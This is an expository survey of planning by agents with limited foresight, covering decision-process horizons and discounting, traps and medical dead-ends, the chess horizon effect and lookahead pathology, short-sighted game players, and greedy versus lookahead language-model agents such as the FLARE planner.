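# Planning under limited foresight: how to specify and judge agents that cannot see the full consequences of their actions

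## What it means to plan without seeing the outcome

An agent plans under limited foresight when it can work out only some of the consequences of its actions before it has to act. A chess program cannot follow every line of play to the end of the game, and a doctor prescribes a drug before knowing whether the patient will recover. Computer scientists, control engineers and lawyers have all asked how such an agent should choose and how others should judge its choice afterwards.

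Much of the vocabulary comes from the Markov decision process, a mathematical model of choice over time. A state is a description of the situation at one moment. In each state the agent picks an action, which leads to a new state, perhaps with an element of chance, and yields a reward, a number that measures how good or bad that step was. A policy is a rule that gives an action for every state. To compare whole courses of action, the agent combines the rewards into one figure, the return. The textbook section *Decision Processes* sets out several ways to do this and mostly uses a weighted sum:

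r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …

The discount factor γ is a number from 0 up to 1. At γ = 0 only the next reward counts, and the closer γ is to 1, the more the distant future matters.

The planning horizon is how many steps ahead a planner works out the consequences of its actions. Lookahead is the process of working them out before choosing an action. *Agent Design Space*, another section of the same textbook, illustrates planning horizons with a dog that comes when called to get a reward a little later, but plausibly does nothing to get one several months away. A planner that looks only one step ahead is called greedy, or myopic.

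### Left or right

Suppose an agent stands between two doors. The left door gives an immediate reward of 3 and leads into a room with no exit, where every later reward is 0. The right door leads into a corridor, where the first two steps give 0 and the third gives 10. For now, rewards are not discounted (γ = 1).

With a planning horizon of two steps, the agent compares 3 with 0 and goes left. With a horizon of three steps, it compares 3 with 10 and goes right. In both cases it aims to collect as much reward as possible.

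An end-of-horizon estimate can also get the agent through the right-hand door, without a longer horizon. It is a score for a state at the edge of the horizon that stands in for everything after that state. If the agent looks only one step ahead but scores the corridor at 8 and the closed room at 0, it goes right.

| Planner | Left | Right | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two steps, no estimate | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 = 0 | Left |
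| Three steps, no estimate | 3 + 0 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 0 + 10 = 10 | Right |
| One step, with estimates | 3 + 0 = 3 | 0 + 8 = 8 | Right |

The agent's score of 8 for the corridor is wrong, since the corridor is worth 10. The error does no harm here, because the agent goes right whenever it scores the corridor more than 3 points above the closed room. If it had scored the corridor at 2, it would have gone left.

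*Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (Bertsekas, 2024) bases its account of lookahead on the Bellman equation. Written in terms of rewards, the equation sets the best achievable value of a state equal to the highest available sum of the next reward and the (discounted) value of the state that follows. A planner that had the exact values could therefore act optimally by looking one step ahead and wouldn't need a longer horizon, but in practice it has only approximations.

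Even the two-step planner used an implicit estimate. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* (2020) treats a planner that stops at its horizon as one that scores every state there at zero. That score was correct for the closed room but 10 too low for the far end of the corridor. A longer horizon can thus make up for a worse estimate, and vice versa. According to *Planning with a Receding Horizon for Manipulation in Clutter* (2018), a robotics paper, a robot that plans all the way to its goal ignores its estimate, while one with a horizon of zero depends on it entirely. A robot with a short horizon between these extremes uses both planning and the estimate.

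Discounting can produce the same behaviour as a short horizon, but it does so by giving later rewards less weight rather than hiding them from the agent. With γ = 0.5, the 10 at the end of the corridor counts for only 10 × 0.25 = 2.5, so the agent goes left even if it can see the whole way. *The Dependence of Effective Planning Horizon on Model Accuracy* (Jiang, Kulesza and colleagues, 2015) keeps discounting and foresight separate by distinguishing the evaluation horizon, which is part of the problem, from the planning horizon, which is a setting of the planner. Some planning programs convert the discount factor into a horizon of 1/(1 − γ) steps. By that rule γ = 0.5 gives two steps and γ = 2/3 gives three, and in the example the agent does go left at 0.5 and right at 2/3.

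When outcomes depend on chance, a planner can use the same method by averaging over the states that might follow. *Decision Processes* uses the example of Sam, who decides each weekend whether to party or relax. When Sam is sick, partying has a reward of 2 and relaxing has a reward of 0, so a one-step planner would party. But Sam has a 50% chance of recovering after relaxing and only 10% after partying. With a second step of lookahead (at γ = 0.8), relaxing has the higher value, 4.8 against 4.24. Two steps are enough to find the best long-run policy, even though Sam's weekends go on forever. How much foresight an agent needs depends on how long its actions take to show their effects.

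### Replanning and traps

Many planners revise their plans as they act. With a receding horizon, the agent plans several steps ahead, carries out only the first, and then plans again from the new state. Bertsekas identifies this as the most common design in model predictive control, a family of methods for controlling machinery and industrial processes. Replanning lets the agent consider later consequences as it moves. If the two-step planner starts one step down the corridor, it will find the 10 and keep going, but replanning cannot help it once it has gone left.

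The closed room is a trap, meaning a state that breaks no rule yet but from which the agent can no longer avoid a bad outcome, in this case losing the 10. Agents often get no signal when they enter a trap. In an example from *TW-CRL* (2025), a robot accidentally pushes an object off a table and can no longer complete its task, but it receives no negative reward. The closed room is even more misleading because it gives the agent a reward of 3.

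Traps also occur in medicine. In *Medical Dead-ends and Learning to Identify High-risk States and Treatments*, Fatemi, Killian and colleagues (2021) studied dead-ends in intensive care, which are states from which a patient will die whatever treatment follows. Their method relies on a reward of −1 for a death and 0 for everything else, with no discounting. The best achievable return from a state is then the negative of the lowest achievable probability of death, so in a dead-end it is exactly −1. A planner that had these values could recognise a trap by looking only one treatment ahead. The researchers trained neural networks to approximate the values from the records of patients with sepsis. They estimated that 12% of the treatments given to terminally ill patients reduced the chance of survival, some as early as 24 hours before death. Nobody could try the alternative treatments on those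 patients, so this estimate depends on the accuracy of the networks.

Control engineers often guard against traps by requiring each plan to end in a terminal safe set, a set of states from which a known fallback behaviour can keep the system safe forever. Chess programs without a similar safeguard can fail to count a loss just beyond their search depth, a problem called the horizon effect.

### Why foresight runs short

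One reason an agent cannot see the full consequences of its actions is limited computation. With two possible actions at each step, there are four sequences of two steps and more than a million sequences of twenty. Computing also takes time. In an example from *Agent Design Space*, an agent's plan improves as it computes, but the value of acting falls with delay. The agent does best to stop computing after about 2.5 units of time. If it continues past 4.3, it would have done better to act on its first guess. Bounded rationality, in this sense, means choosing the best action one can find within these limits.

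*Online Bayesian Goal Inference for Boundedly-Rational Planning Agents* (Zhi-Xuan, Mann and colleagues, 2020) models an agent with limited foresight in a maze of doors, keys and gems. Each key opens one door. The agent searches for a plan within a limited budget, acts on a partial plan, and then searches again. In one run, it uses its first key on a door that brings it closer to its target gem, instead of collecting two other keys it needed, and can then never reach the gem. The agent had all the information it needed, and a longer search would have prevented the mistake.

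A wrong or uncertain model of the world is a different problem, and more computation does not solve it. *Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) shows this with two actions. In one world, action *a* gives a reward of 1 every time, and a single use of action *b* leads to a trap, a state that gives a reward of 0 forever. In another world, *a* and *b* are swapped. An agent that does not know which world it is in has no safe way to find out, and whatever rule it follows, its expected loss grows in proportion to time in at least one of the worlds. Kosoy points out that most theoretical guarantees for learning agents either assume that no mistake is fatal or accept many fatal mistakes during training. Her own guarantee relies on an adviser who never enters traps and has some chance of picking the best action. If the agent starts with a finite list of possible worlds that includes the true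 one, the number of decisions it hands to the adviser grows only as about the fourth root of the effective horizon.

Looking further ahead can do harm when the model is poor. Jiang and colleagues generated 1,000 random decision problems with ten states and two actions each, and let planners estimate the dynamics from between 5 and 50 short trial runs. They scored the resulting policies in the true problem with a discount factor of γ = 0.99. Planning with a lower γ could give better results, and the best γ tended to rise with the amount of data. They attribute this to overfitting. At γ = 0 only the policy that takes the largest immediate reward can be optimal (barring ties). As γ rises, more policies become candidates, which increases the chance that a fluke in the data will make a bad one look best. In the planner's own estimated model, a longer horizon always seems to help. *Learning Off-Policy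 with Online Planning* reaches a compatible conclusion, that lookahead helps when the errors in the end-of-horizon estimate outweigh those in the model.

A model that predicts the next step accurately does not necessarily produce good plans. *The Evaluation Protocol Determines the Result* (2026) compares three versions of a learned world model on a single navigation task, with one-step prediction errors that differ by up to a factor of seven. The more accurate versions produced better plans at short horizons, but at the longer horizon the two most accurate did worse than random actions. The paper suggests that a more accurate model leads the planner to commit to extreme actions whose harm does not show until the horizon ends. This explanation remains a conjecture, and the paper limits the result to this task, planner and class of model.

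Finally, some possibilities may not have occurred to the planner. *MDPs with Unawareness* (Halpern, Rong and Saxena, 2010) gives the examples of someone who buys insurance without being aware of every contingency and someone who plays a video game without knowing all the moves the game allows. An uncertain planner can assign probabilities to the outcomes on its list, but an unaware planner's list is incomplete. The paper considers a decision maker who realises that she is unaware of some actions and explores to find them, which is reasonable in a video game but much less so where there are traps. Chess programs, braking controllers, reward schemes for language models and the law of negligence mostly raise problems of computation and faulty models, and unawareness less often.

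### Whose foresight, and judged when

An agent's evaluator and the person who wrote its objective may also have limited foresight. If the evaluator watches only the first two steps, going left scores 3 and going right scores 0, so an agent that sees the whole corridor and goes right gets the worse mark. If the objective itself counts only the first two rewards, an agent with perfect foresight goes left and makes no planning error. *Agent Design Space* gives the more familiar example of a teacher who optimises student evaluations, and who may let students avoid hard work and give them good marks anyway. The teacher may have planned flawlessly, but whoever chose evaluations as the measure did not look far enough ahead to ask whether the students would learn anything.

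All of these can look alike from outside because the behaviour is the same, but they have different remedies. In some cases the agent needs a longer search or a better estimate, in others the evaluator needs to assess the result later, and in others the objective's writer needs to write a new one. An observer who assumes that the agent plans perfectly may also misread its goal, as could easily happen with the agent that wasted its key.

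A choice can be judged ex ante, by what the agent could have known when it made the choice, or ex post, by how the choice turned out. Suppose the corridor gives a reward of 10 nine times out of ten and nothing otherwise. Going right is then worth 9 on average, and an agent that goes right and finds nothing has chosen well ex ante and badly ex post. The hospital figure of 12% is closer to an ex post finding, because it comes from networks trained on the outcomes of many patients, which the doctor at the bedside did not have. It does not establish that the doctor should have known better.

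People can disagree about "what could be known." The two-step planner that went left calculated correctly, but one more step of search would have changed its choice. Stopping early was a fault if it had time for that step, but if a deadline ruled the step out, the fault lies with whoever set the deadline or failed to supply a decent estimate. Courts must draw a similar line in negligence cases when they decide whether harm was reasonably foreseeable.

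Three questions therefore apply to both a chess program and a defendant in court. The first is what stands in for the part of the future that the agent does not work out. The one-step planner used two numbers, 8 and 0. The second is what anyone can guarantee about the result. The one-step planner is guaranteed to go right as long as the errors in its two numbers add up to less than 7. The third is what others can fairly hold the agent to, given what it could have known.

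## Chess programs and losses beyond the search depth

In chess, the opponent chooses every second move, so a program cannot just look for the sequence of moves with the best ending. The standard method, minimax search, assumes that the opponent will always make the reply that is worst for the program.

The program lists its legal moves, the opponent's replies to each, its own answers to those replies, and so on down to a fixed depth. Depth is measured in plies, where one ply is one move by one side. At the bottom of this tree of moves, a scoring function gives each position a number, based mostly on material. On the usual scale a pawn counts 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9. The program then works back up the tree, giving each position the highest of the scores directly below it if the program is to move, and the lowest if the opponent is. Suppose taking a pawn allows replies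 that lead to scores of +3 and −1, while castling allows replies that lead to 0 and +1. Taking the pawn is then worth −1 and castling 0, so the program castles.

The scoring function is the program's end-of-horizon estimate and its only information about the rest of the game. Hans Berliner, a computer scientist and former world champion of correspondence chess, gave a simple example of the danger of relying on it. A program that searches one ply captures a rook with its queen, because material is level right after the capture and the search stops before the opponent takes the queen.

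### The doomed bishop

Berliner (1973) named this kind of error the horizon effect in *Some Necessary Conditions for a Master Chess Program*. It arises from how the scoring function interacts with the rule that stops the search. His doctoral thesis, *Chess as Problem Solving* (Berliner, 1974), illustrates it with a white bishop that White cannot save. In *Darkness on the Horizon (1)*, Friedel (2020) retells the example in modern notation, which names each square by a letter for its column and a number for its row.

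A black pawn attacks White's bishop on a4. If the bishop retreats to b3, another black pawn advances to c4 and traps it. White is to move, and the program searches three plies.

| Line in the search | Result at the last position | Black's next move |
|---|---|---|
| Bishop to b3; pawn to c4; any move | White loses the bishop | Takes the bishop |
| Pawn to e5; pawn takes bishop; pawn takes knight | White has a knight for the bishop | Not needed for the example |
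| Pawn to e5; pawn takes pawn; bishop to b3 | White is one pawn down | Pawn to c4, trapping the bishop |

The program advances its pawn to e5, attacking a black knight, so Black does better to take the pawn than the bishop. The bishop then retreats to b3, which is the third and last ply of the search. No capture wins the bishop in that position, so the program scores it as safe, with the loss of only a pawn. The search stops just before the fourth ply, when Black can trap the bishop.

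After Black takes the pawn, the program searches again and finds the bishop still under attack. It now gives up a rook for a black bishop, because Black must spend a move recapturing and the white bishop can again reach b3 on the last ply. Then Black's pawn goes to c4. White has lost a pawn, a rook for a bishop, and the bishop it was trying to save. In the corridor example, replanning brought a later reward into view, but here it lets the program repeat its mistake. Berliner had seen programs continue like this for five or six moves and go from well ahead to hopelessly behind.

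He called this the negative horizon effect. He also described a positive horizon effect, in which a program takes an advantage too early or counts one that will not last. In one example, White would like a knight on e5, but a black pawn can drive it away at once. A five-ply search finds that if White first exchanges pawns and rooks, the knight lands on e5 on the fifth ply. The search stops before the sixth ply, when the pawn drives the knight away, so the program commits White to exchanges that gain nothing.

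### Quiescence search and its limits

A common fix is quiescence search, in which the program follows the captures from an unstable position until the position is quiet, and only then scores it. This is enough to stop the queen from taking the defended rook. It also helps in one line of the bishop example, where the bishop takes the pawn on c4. A plain material count puts White a pawn ahead, but quiescence search finds that another pawn recaptures.

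Quiescence search does not prevent the doomed-bishop error, because the pawn's advance to c4 is not a capture. Berliner traced the error to using two searches with different rules, a main search that considers many kinds of move and a quiescence search that considers only a few. Changing the order of moves in a line can shift a problem out of the main search and into the quiescence search, which never examines the move that would expose it. The line then gets too high a score, and because the program picks the line with the highest score, it tends to pick these overrated lines. A later cutoff changes where this happens but does not prevent it.

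Richard Greenblatt's 1967 program, which played in human tournaments, searched two plies further along a line whenever that line became its new best. This search extension exposes the threat to the bishop. According to Berliner, however, it can only detect threats that take one move to carry out.

His own solution was to apply the same rules throughout the search and let each line end when its problems were resolved. He also suggested recording every threat the search found, so that the quiescence search could check whether it remained. His program CAPS-II considered so few moves per position that it regularly searched to ten plies, against five for the best programs of the time. It solved some deep tactical problems that those programs could not, but it missed others that a shallow exhaustive search would have solved, and it played weak complete games.

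Berliner also argued in 1973 that programs of the prevailing design could not be extended to master strength, which proved too pessimistic. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* (2022) credits the success of Deep Blue, the IBM machine that beat the world champion in 1997, largely to hardware that allowed deeper minimax search. Greater depth makes the horizon effect rarer because a program needs more diversions to delay a loss past a later cutoff. In 1983, Friedel showed how home chess computers threw away a won ending by giving up pawn after pawn to save a rook. When he republished the article in 2020, he tried to recreate the blunder with a modern engine, but the engine won easily even with a thousandth of a second per move.

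### A bound on the loss

For an agent with discounted rewards and no opponent, the maximum loss from a wrong end-of-horizon estimate can be stated precisely. Suppose the agent plans with a receding horizon of H steps and its estimates are never off by more than e. It scores each plan by the discounted rewards of the H steps plus γᴴ times the estimate for the final state.

The derivation begins with two facts used in the analysis in *How to Combine Tree-Search Methods in Reinforcement Learning* (Efroni, Dalal and colleagues, 2018). First, each step of search shrinks the error in the scores. Search rescores each state with the Bellman equation, which multiplies the following state's score by γ. The rewards are exact, so an error of e in the old scores becomes an error of at most γe in the new ones. Second, an agent looking H steps ahead makes the same choice as a one-step planner whose scores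 come from H − 1 steps of search. Those scores are off by at most γᴴ⁻¹e.

A one-step planner discounts its scores once more, so it can overrate one action by γᴴe and underrate another by the same amount. The action it picks can therefore be worse than the best one by at most 2γᴴe. The agent may make an error of this size at every step, and the discounted errors add up to

2γᴴe × (1 + γ + γ² + …) = 2γᴴe / (1 − γ).

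When H = 1, this is the bound that *TD-M(PC)²* (2025) gives for a one-step greedy policy. For γ = 0.95 and e = 1, the upper bound on the loss is 38 at H = 1, about 24 at H = 10 and about 3 at H = 50.

If every reward lies between 0 and 1, the best possible return at γ = 0.95 is 20, so a bound of 38 or 24 rules out nothing. The bound first falls below 20 at H = 14. Planning 50 steps ahead instead of 10 lowers the bound from 24 to 3, but with two actions per step the agent has about a trillion times as many sequences to search. A one-step planner could also have a bound of 3 if its estimates were accurate to within 0.08.

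The bound assumes that the agent has an exact model, that it finds the best H-step plan, and that the error stays within e in every state, even those the agent rarely visits. *Blending MPC & Value Function Approximation for Efficient Reinforcement Learning* (2020) extends the one-step bound to an inexact model. If state values span 20 points, a model error of 0.01 in its formula raises the bound from 38 to about 42. *Learning Off-Policy with Online Planning* gives a related H-step bound that adds one term for a search that misses the best plan and another for model errors that build up over the steps.

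Many programs learn their estimates from their own searches, and Efroni and colleagues show that this can make the estimates worse. A natural method is to choose actions by H-step lookahead, follow the resulting policy for m steps, and update the estimates using the old estimates at the end of those steps. In the worst case, this multiplies the largest error by γᵐ + γᴴ, where γ is the discount factor. With γ = 0.95, m = 1 and H = 10, that is about 1.55, so the error grows. If the program instead updates from the values its search has already computed for the positions one step ahead, the error shrinks by a factor of γᴴ, or about 0.6, provided the starting estimates meet a consistency condition. Giraffe, a chess program from 2015, learned in this way.

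### When deeper search makes worse decisions

Chess has no discounting, so a checkmate counts as much on move 60 as on move 20. That means γ = 1, where the bound divides by zero and guarantees nothing. In his 1979 doctoral dissertation at Duke University, Dana Nau found that deeper minimax search makes decisions worse in some game trees. Researchers call this lookahead pathology, or game tree pathology.

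A simple game shows how searching deeper can make a program's judgement of a position less reliable than scoring the position directly. Each position offers two moves and is either won or lost for the side to move. A position is won if at least one move leaves the opponent in a lost position. Suppose that every won position has exactly one winning move, and that the scoring function misjudges 5% of positions, independently of one another and equally often at every depth. If the program searches one ply ahead, it recognises a lost position only if it judges both of the following positions correctly, so its chance of a mistake rises from 5% to 9.75%. For a won position, the chance falls only slightly, to 4.75%. For won and lost positions alike, the chance is about 9% after two plies, 16% after four and 25% after six.

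The main reply is that positions in real games resemble nearby positions. A player who is a rook ahead is usually still ahead after most sensible moves. If both moves in a won position win, the search overlooks the win only when it misjudges both, which happens 0.25% of the time if the errors remain independent. Lookahead then reduces errors instead of increasing them. *Lookahead Pathology in Monte-Carlo Tree Search* describes how Nau and colleagues brought the competing explanations together in 2010 and found the problem most pronounced in games with many moves per position, little similarity between nearby positions, and a scoring function with few distinct values. The problem was not widespread in real games, but it occurred in some sub-games of chess and in variants of Kalah, a board game played with seeds.

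Real games also end at different depths. *A Cure for Pathological Behavior in Games that Use Minimax* (Abramson 2013, first presented in 1985) compared two scoring functions in the same game-playing program. Deeper search led to worse moves when the function recognised wins only at the bottom of the tree, but not when it could recognise them at various levels. When the program recognises a win early, it gives that position an exact score, so errors deeper in the tree cannot affect it.

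*Teamwork under extreme uncertainty* (2022) presents Pokémon as a popular game where the problem does occur. The developers of the paper's program concluded this from their own analysis of games. For each extra turn of lookahead, the program must guess the opponent's choice, the hidden properties of the opponent's team and the outcome of random events. Their explanation is closer to the faulty models of the previous section than to Nau's mechanism, because wrong assumptions about the game accumulate, rather than misjudgments of final positions.

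Even with discounting, searching deeper can increase the actual loss, although the bound on the worst-case loss falls as H rises. In the two-door example, a one-step planner that scored the corridor at 8 and the closed room at 0 went right. If it searches one step further and scores the next stretch of corridor at only 2, left is now worth 3 and right is worth 2, so it goes left.

### Opponents with horizons of their own

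Minimax search assumes that the opponent searches the same tree and scores it the same way. Friedel won half-points from the computers of 1983 because he could see further ahead than they could. In one ending, his king could capture a black knight in the corner, but the machine would then win by marching its own king forward. He moved his king away instead. The machine then searched the winning march, found that it would lose the knight, and gave up a pawn to delay the capture beyond its search depth. Some moves later it gave up another pawn, and the game was drawn. Moving the king away would have been pointless against a strong opponent.

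Game theorists have tried to describe such play in general terms. *Short Sight in Extensive Games* (Grossi and Turrini, 2012) begins with a chess position in which Black has a king on f8 and a pawn on h3, two moves from becoming a queen. White has a king on g5 and pawns on e6 and f7. Black looks two moves ahead and counts material, so it pushes the pawn to h2. White moves its king to f6. Black's only legal move is to promote the pawn, and White then gives checkmate by advancing a pawn to e7. The position after White's king move is a trap in the sense of the previous section, and Black enters it expecting a large advantage.

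In Grossi and Turrini's model, a sight function specifies which continuations a player can see from each position. Players use a fixed ranking of features, such as checkmate and then material, to evaluate the positions where their sight ends. Each player solves the visible part of the game by working backwards from those positions, makes the first move of that solution, and repeats the process at the next turn. Grossi and Turrini prove that every such game has an equilibrium, a set of strategies in which each move is the best one within the mover's sight. Short-sighted players can therefore act consistently, but this does not guarantee them a good outcome. Black's play in the example fits the model.

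The model also has each player assume that the others see at least as much as he does, so it cannot represent Friedel's trick. *Computing rational decisions in extensive games with limited foresight* (Turrini, 2018) lets players hold beliefs about what their opponents can see, what those opponents believe about others, and so on. In the paper's example, Ann can end the game with outcome *g* or pass the move to Bob. Bob can end it with *f* or pass to Charles, who can choose *d* or *e*. Ann likes *d* best and *g* next, while Bob prefers *e* to *f* and *f* to *d*. Ann believes that Charles can see only *d* but that Bob thinks Charles can see only *e*. She therefore passes, expecting Bob to pass in the hope of *e* and Charles to choose *d*. If Bob shared her view of Charles, he would choose *f*, which she likes less than *g*.

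Turrini proves that a solution always exists and that a program can compute one in time that grows roughly with the square of the number of possible sequences of moves. Chess has far too many sequences for this to be feasible. Players in this model also cannot assume that an opponent sees any part of the game that they don't see themselves. A short-sighted player can therefore exploit an opponent who sees less far but cannot guard against one who sees further.

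*Limited Lookahead in Imperfect-Information Games* (Kroer and Sandholm, 2019) studies how a fully rational player with unlimited lookahead can best play against an opponent with limited lookahead. The rational player commits to a strategy, and the opponent responds by maximising the expected score a fixed number of moves ahead. Finding the best strategy to commit to is easy if the opponent looks only one move ahead, has no hidden information to reason about, and breaks ties either by a fixed rule or against the rational player. Otherwise the problem is NP-hard, meaning that no known method solves every large case in a reasonable time.

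The researchers tested the model on two small poker games. The limited player's scores were the exact expected values of each position in an equilibrium of the game, which is more than any real player would know. In Kuhn poker, which uses three cards, a rational first player could still exploit an opponent who looked one move ahead, but not one who looked two moves ahead. When the researchers added random errors to the scores, the exploiter's winnings rose steadily at both depths. In a larger game with two kings and two jacks, looking one move further helped the limited player a good deal when the errors were small, but under one of the two error models it made almost no difference when they were large.

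In a Markov decision process, exact values make one-step lookahead optimal. This fails in poker because the equilibrium value of a hand assumes that the opponent will keep playing the equilibrium, and an exploiter deviates from it. Kroer and Sandholm also prove that exact equilibrium values are not enough in general, although they gave some protection in some of the experiments. Pluribus, the first program to play multi-player no-limit Texas hold'em at a superhuman level, dealt with this by letting each player at the edge of the search choose among several ways of playing out the rest of the game, instead of fixing one continuation. The search therefore could not depend on a convenient reply.

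To exploit an opponent's short lookahead, a player must know the opponent's scoring function, and Kroer and Sandholm warn that a player who has it wrong can be exploited instead. Their method also failed to solve a poker game with 1,935 positions within two hours, so their experiments are better evidence of the weaknesses of short lookahead than of how often a player could exploit those weaknesses in a full-sized game.

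### Judging depth and scoring together

Black's pawn move to h2 is correct for a three-ply search that counts material, but it loses by force. One more ply would reveal the checkmate. A scoring function that penalised a king with no safe squares could also steer a three-ply search away from the move. Whether three plies are enough therefore depends on how the program scores the positions where its search stops. CAPS-II searched twice as deep as its rivals but played worse chess. Language-model agents that compare actions several steps ahead also need to be checked for both how far they look and how they score the states they reach. Controllers with terminal safe sets build part of this check into the plan.

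An evaluator who checks only whether the program found the highest-scoring move will approve both the push to h2 and the pawn sacrifice for the doomed bishop. To catch these errors, the evaluator has to search further than the program did or play the position out, preferably starting from positions where a loss lies just beyond the cutoff. The program calculated correctly in both cases, so any fault lies in the choice of depth and scoring function. Programmers in 1960 might have said that nobody had explained the danger. After 1973, a designer who combined a fixed cutoff with a captures-only quiescence search could foresee that the program would sometimes give up a pawn without saving a bishop it was bound to lose, even though the program's own search could not detect the error.

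## Language-model agents that score one step at a time

A language-model agent uses a language model to choose actions, such as searching a database or moving objects in a simulated kitchen. Many of these agents write out their reasoning before they act (chain-of-thought). In *Why Reasoning Fails to Plan*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) argue that such an agent can reason well at every step and still plan badly, because it picks whichever action looks best at the time. It resembles a chess program that considers only its own next move and relies on a scoring function to judge the resulting position.

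In this model, the agent follows a greedy policy, taking the action with the highest immediate score in each state. The environment is deterministic, and the agent knows where each action leads. Its failures must therefore come from how it chooses actions, not from bad luck or a faulty model of the environment.

### What a greedy score can miss

Wang and colleagues prove that greedy choice can be arbitrarily bad. If an agent scores action *a* above action *b*, there is an environment where neither action gives an immediate reward, *a* leads to no later reward, and *b* leads to a reward of M on the next step. The agent takes *a* and gets 0 instead of M, which can be as large as one likes.

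Beam search is a common remedy. It keeps the best few partial plans at each step instead of only one, but it still ranks them by the sum of the same scores. Suppose the beam keeps eight plans, and nine worthless actions score 1 while the only valuable action scores 0. The agent then drops the valuable action before it can see any reward. A wider beam fails in the same way if there are enough worthless actions that score 1 to fill it.

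Lookahead solves the original problem. An agent that simulates each action and the step after it finds totals of 0 and M, so it takes *b*. The paper calls this one-step lookahead, although it counts two rewards and so has a planning horizon of two steps.

A longer horizon helps only if it reaches the reward. Take a task of H steps (H is now the length of the whole task) and a planner that counts the next k rewards and scores everything later at zero. In the worst case, it loses at least

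R × ⌊(H − 1) / (k + 1)⌋,

where R is the largest reward for a single step and the brackets mean rounding down. The proof uses a row of junctions. At each one, both branches pay nothing for k steps, and then one pays R and the other pays 0. The planner finds a tie and breaks it with a misleading score. As at the two doors, replanning comes too late. With H = 31 and R = 1, the planner loses 10 if k = 2, 5 if k = 5, and 2 if k = 14. The bound for chess programs limited how much an agent could lose, whereas this is a loss that an agent really suffers in some environment.

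In each proof, the researchers can choose an environment where the score is misleading. A greedy agent with exact long-run values would choose perfectly, so how far the argument applies to real agents depends on how well a language model's scores reflect later consequences.

### Wrong turns in a knowledge graph

Wang and colleagues ran their main experiments on knowledge graphs, databases that store facts as links between entities. For example, to find the birthplace of a film's director, an agent follows one link from the film to the director and another from the director to the birthplace. Questions in the WebQSP collection mostly need one or two links, and those in ComplexWebQuestions (CWQ) typically need two to four. For each question, the researchers supplied a part of the graph guaranteed to contain a path to the answer. They kept the language model (LLaMA 3.1 8B by default) and the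 scores fixed, and changed only how the agent chose its next link.

The greedy agent's accuracy fell quickly as questions required longer paths, and beam search helped only a little. An agent that simulated two steps before choosing was more accurate, and its accuracy fell more slowly.

To find out why, the researchers looked for "myopic traps", which are first links that score highly but lead to a region from which the answer is unreachable or much further away. Some are not strictly traps, since a longer path may still reach the answer. The first three columns of results below combine WebQSP, CWQ and a third collection, GrailQA. The accuracy figures are averages over four language models and two agent frameworks.

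| Agent | Takes a trap first | Average step of first error | Recovers after an error | Accuracy on CWQ | Accuracy on WebQSP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greedy | 55.6% | 1.6 | 5.4% | 59.8% | 78.2% |
| Beam search | 71.9% | 2.0 | 11.4% | 63.3% | 81.8% |
| Two-step lookahead | 23.6% | 2.8 | 22.4% | 66.5% | 84.7% |
| FLARE | 17.8% | 3.2 | 29.7% | 71.8% | 89.9% |

The trap rates presumably cover only questions that contained a trap, because an agent that went wrong on half of all WebQSP questions and rarely recovered could not answer 78% of them correctly. The rates therefore show how the agents behave at a trap, but not how many of their ordinary mistakes come from traps.

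In the most direct test, the researchers chose each agent's first action. The agents all performed equally well when forced to start with a correct link, and all failed when forced to start with a trap. This is good evidence that the first choice caused the failures in these tasks. But the first choice is a large part of the task when a path has only two to four links, so the test is weaker evidence about agents that take hundreds of steps.

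### The FLARE planner

Wang and colleagues' own planner, FLARE (Future-aware Lookahead with Reward Estimation), combines a receding horizon with Monte Carlo tree search, which explores possible futures through repeated simulation. Before each action, a language model proposes up to eight candidates. The planner then runs 16 simulations up to three steps deep, favouring actions that have done well so far or that it has rarely tried. A language model compares the simulated paths and scores each one as a whole. The planner assigns that score to every action on the path, averages the scores for each action, and carries out whichever first action has the highest average.

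FLARE raised accuracy by about 12 percentage points over greedy choice on both CWQ and WebQSP. The small LLaMA model using FLARE beat the much larger GPT-4o using greedy choice in five of six comparisons and fell 0.1 points short in the sixth. The researchers reviewed failed runs by hand and found that FLARE made fewer bad early choices than the other agents. Its remaining failures more often involved going in circles or stopping too soon.

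FLARE uses the score for a simulated path as its end-of-horizon estimate. This estimate matters little on WebQSP and much of CWQ, where three steps are enough to reach the answer. Much of the evidence for FLARE therefore comes from tasks that it could search to the end, and it is less clear how well FLARE judges a path that is far from finished.

### Is step-by-step reasoning really greedy?

The researchers built the single-step agent to take the action with the highest immediate score, so these experiments do not establish that chain-of-thought is greedy. A model that writes out its reasoning can look ahead without a separate search program. For example, it might write that using the last clean pan for the sauce will leave nothing to fry the eggs in, and then pick another pan.

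A model trained by reinforcement learning to complete whole tasks can also learn to favour actions that usually have good later consequences, without spelling those consequences out. Wang and colleagues regard this as planning done in advance and stored in the model. They object that the agent cannot revise its early commitments as it acts.

Their own results suggest that this objection sometimes matters little. They also tested agents on 200 tasks from ALFWorld, a text-based simulation of household chores. ReAct, a standard scheme that alternates written reasoning with actions, completed 61.3% of the tasks, and adding FLARE raised this to 77.8%. An agent trained by reinforcement learning to think before acting reached 77.4%, which is within one task of the FLARE result.

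This makes it doubtful that the knowledge-graph results carry over to the leading agents of 2026. The experiments used two sizes of LLaMA 3.1, GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini, all from 2024. Newer agents trained with extensive reinforcement learning are probably more like the 77.4% agent than the greedy one. They also work on websites and in large bodies of code, where they have no graph that is sure to contain the answer and often cannot simulate an action before taking it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their study does not cover chance, hidden information or changing environments. Their proofs apply to any agent whose scores ignore later consequences. Researchers could test whether a particular agent scores actions this way by repeating the forced-first-action test on tasks with known traps.

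An agent's record on long tasks cannot be used to tell how far ahead it looks, because a task's length does not determine how much lookahead it requires. A cook can follow a forty-step recipe by reading one line at a time, since the recipe's author has already done the planning. ReAct completed most of its ALFWorld tasks, which often require long sequences of actions, without any explicit lookahead. Yet a greedy agent fails on the choice between *a* and *b*, which involves only two steps. The time a person would need for a task, another common measure of what agents can do, has the same limitation.

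### Chains of enabling steps

Some actions are useful only because they make other actions possible. Hassoon and Dredze (2026), in *Capability-Gated Planning*, study such actions in automated science, where a program must decide which experiment to run next. Building a microscope doesn't provide information about a cell, but it allows measurements that do. If a planner scores actions by the information they yield within its horizon, it will assign no value to building the microscope unless the horizon extends to the measurement.

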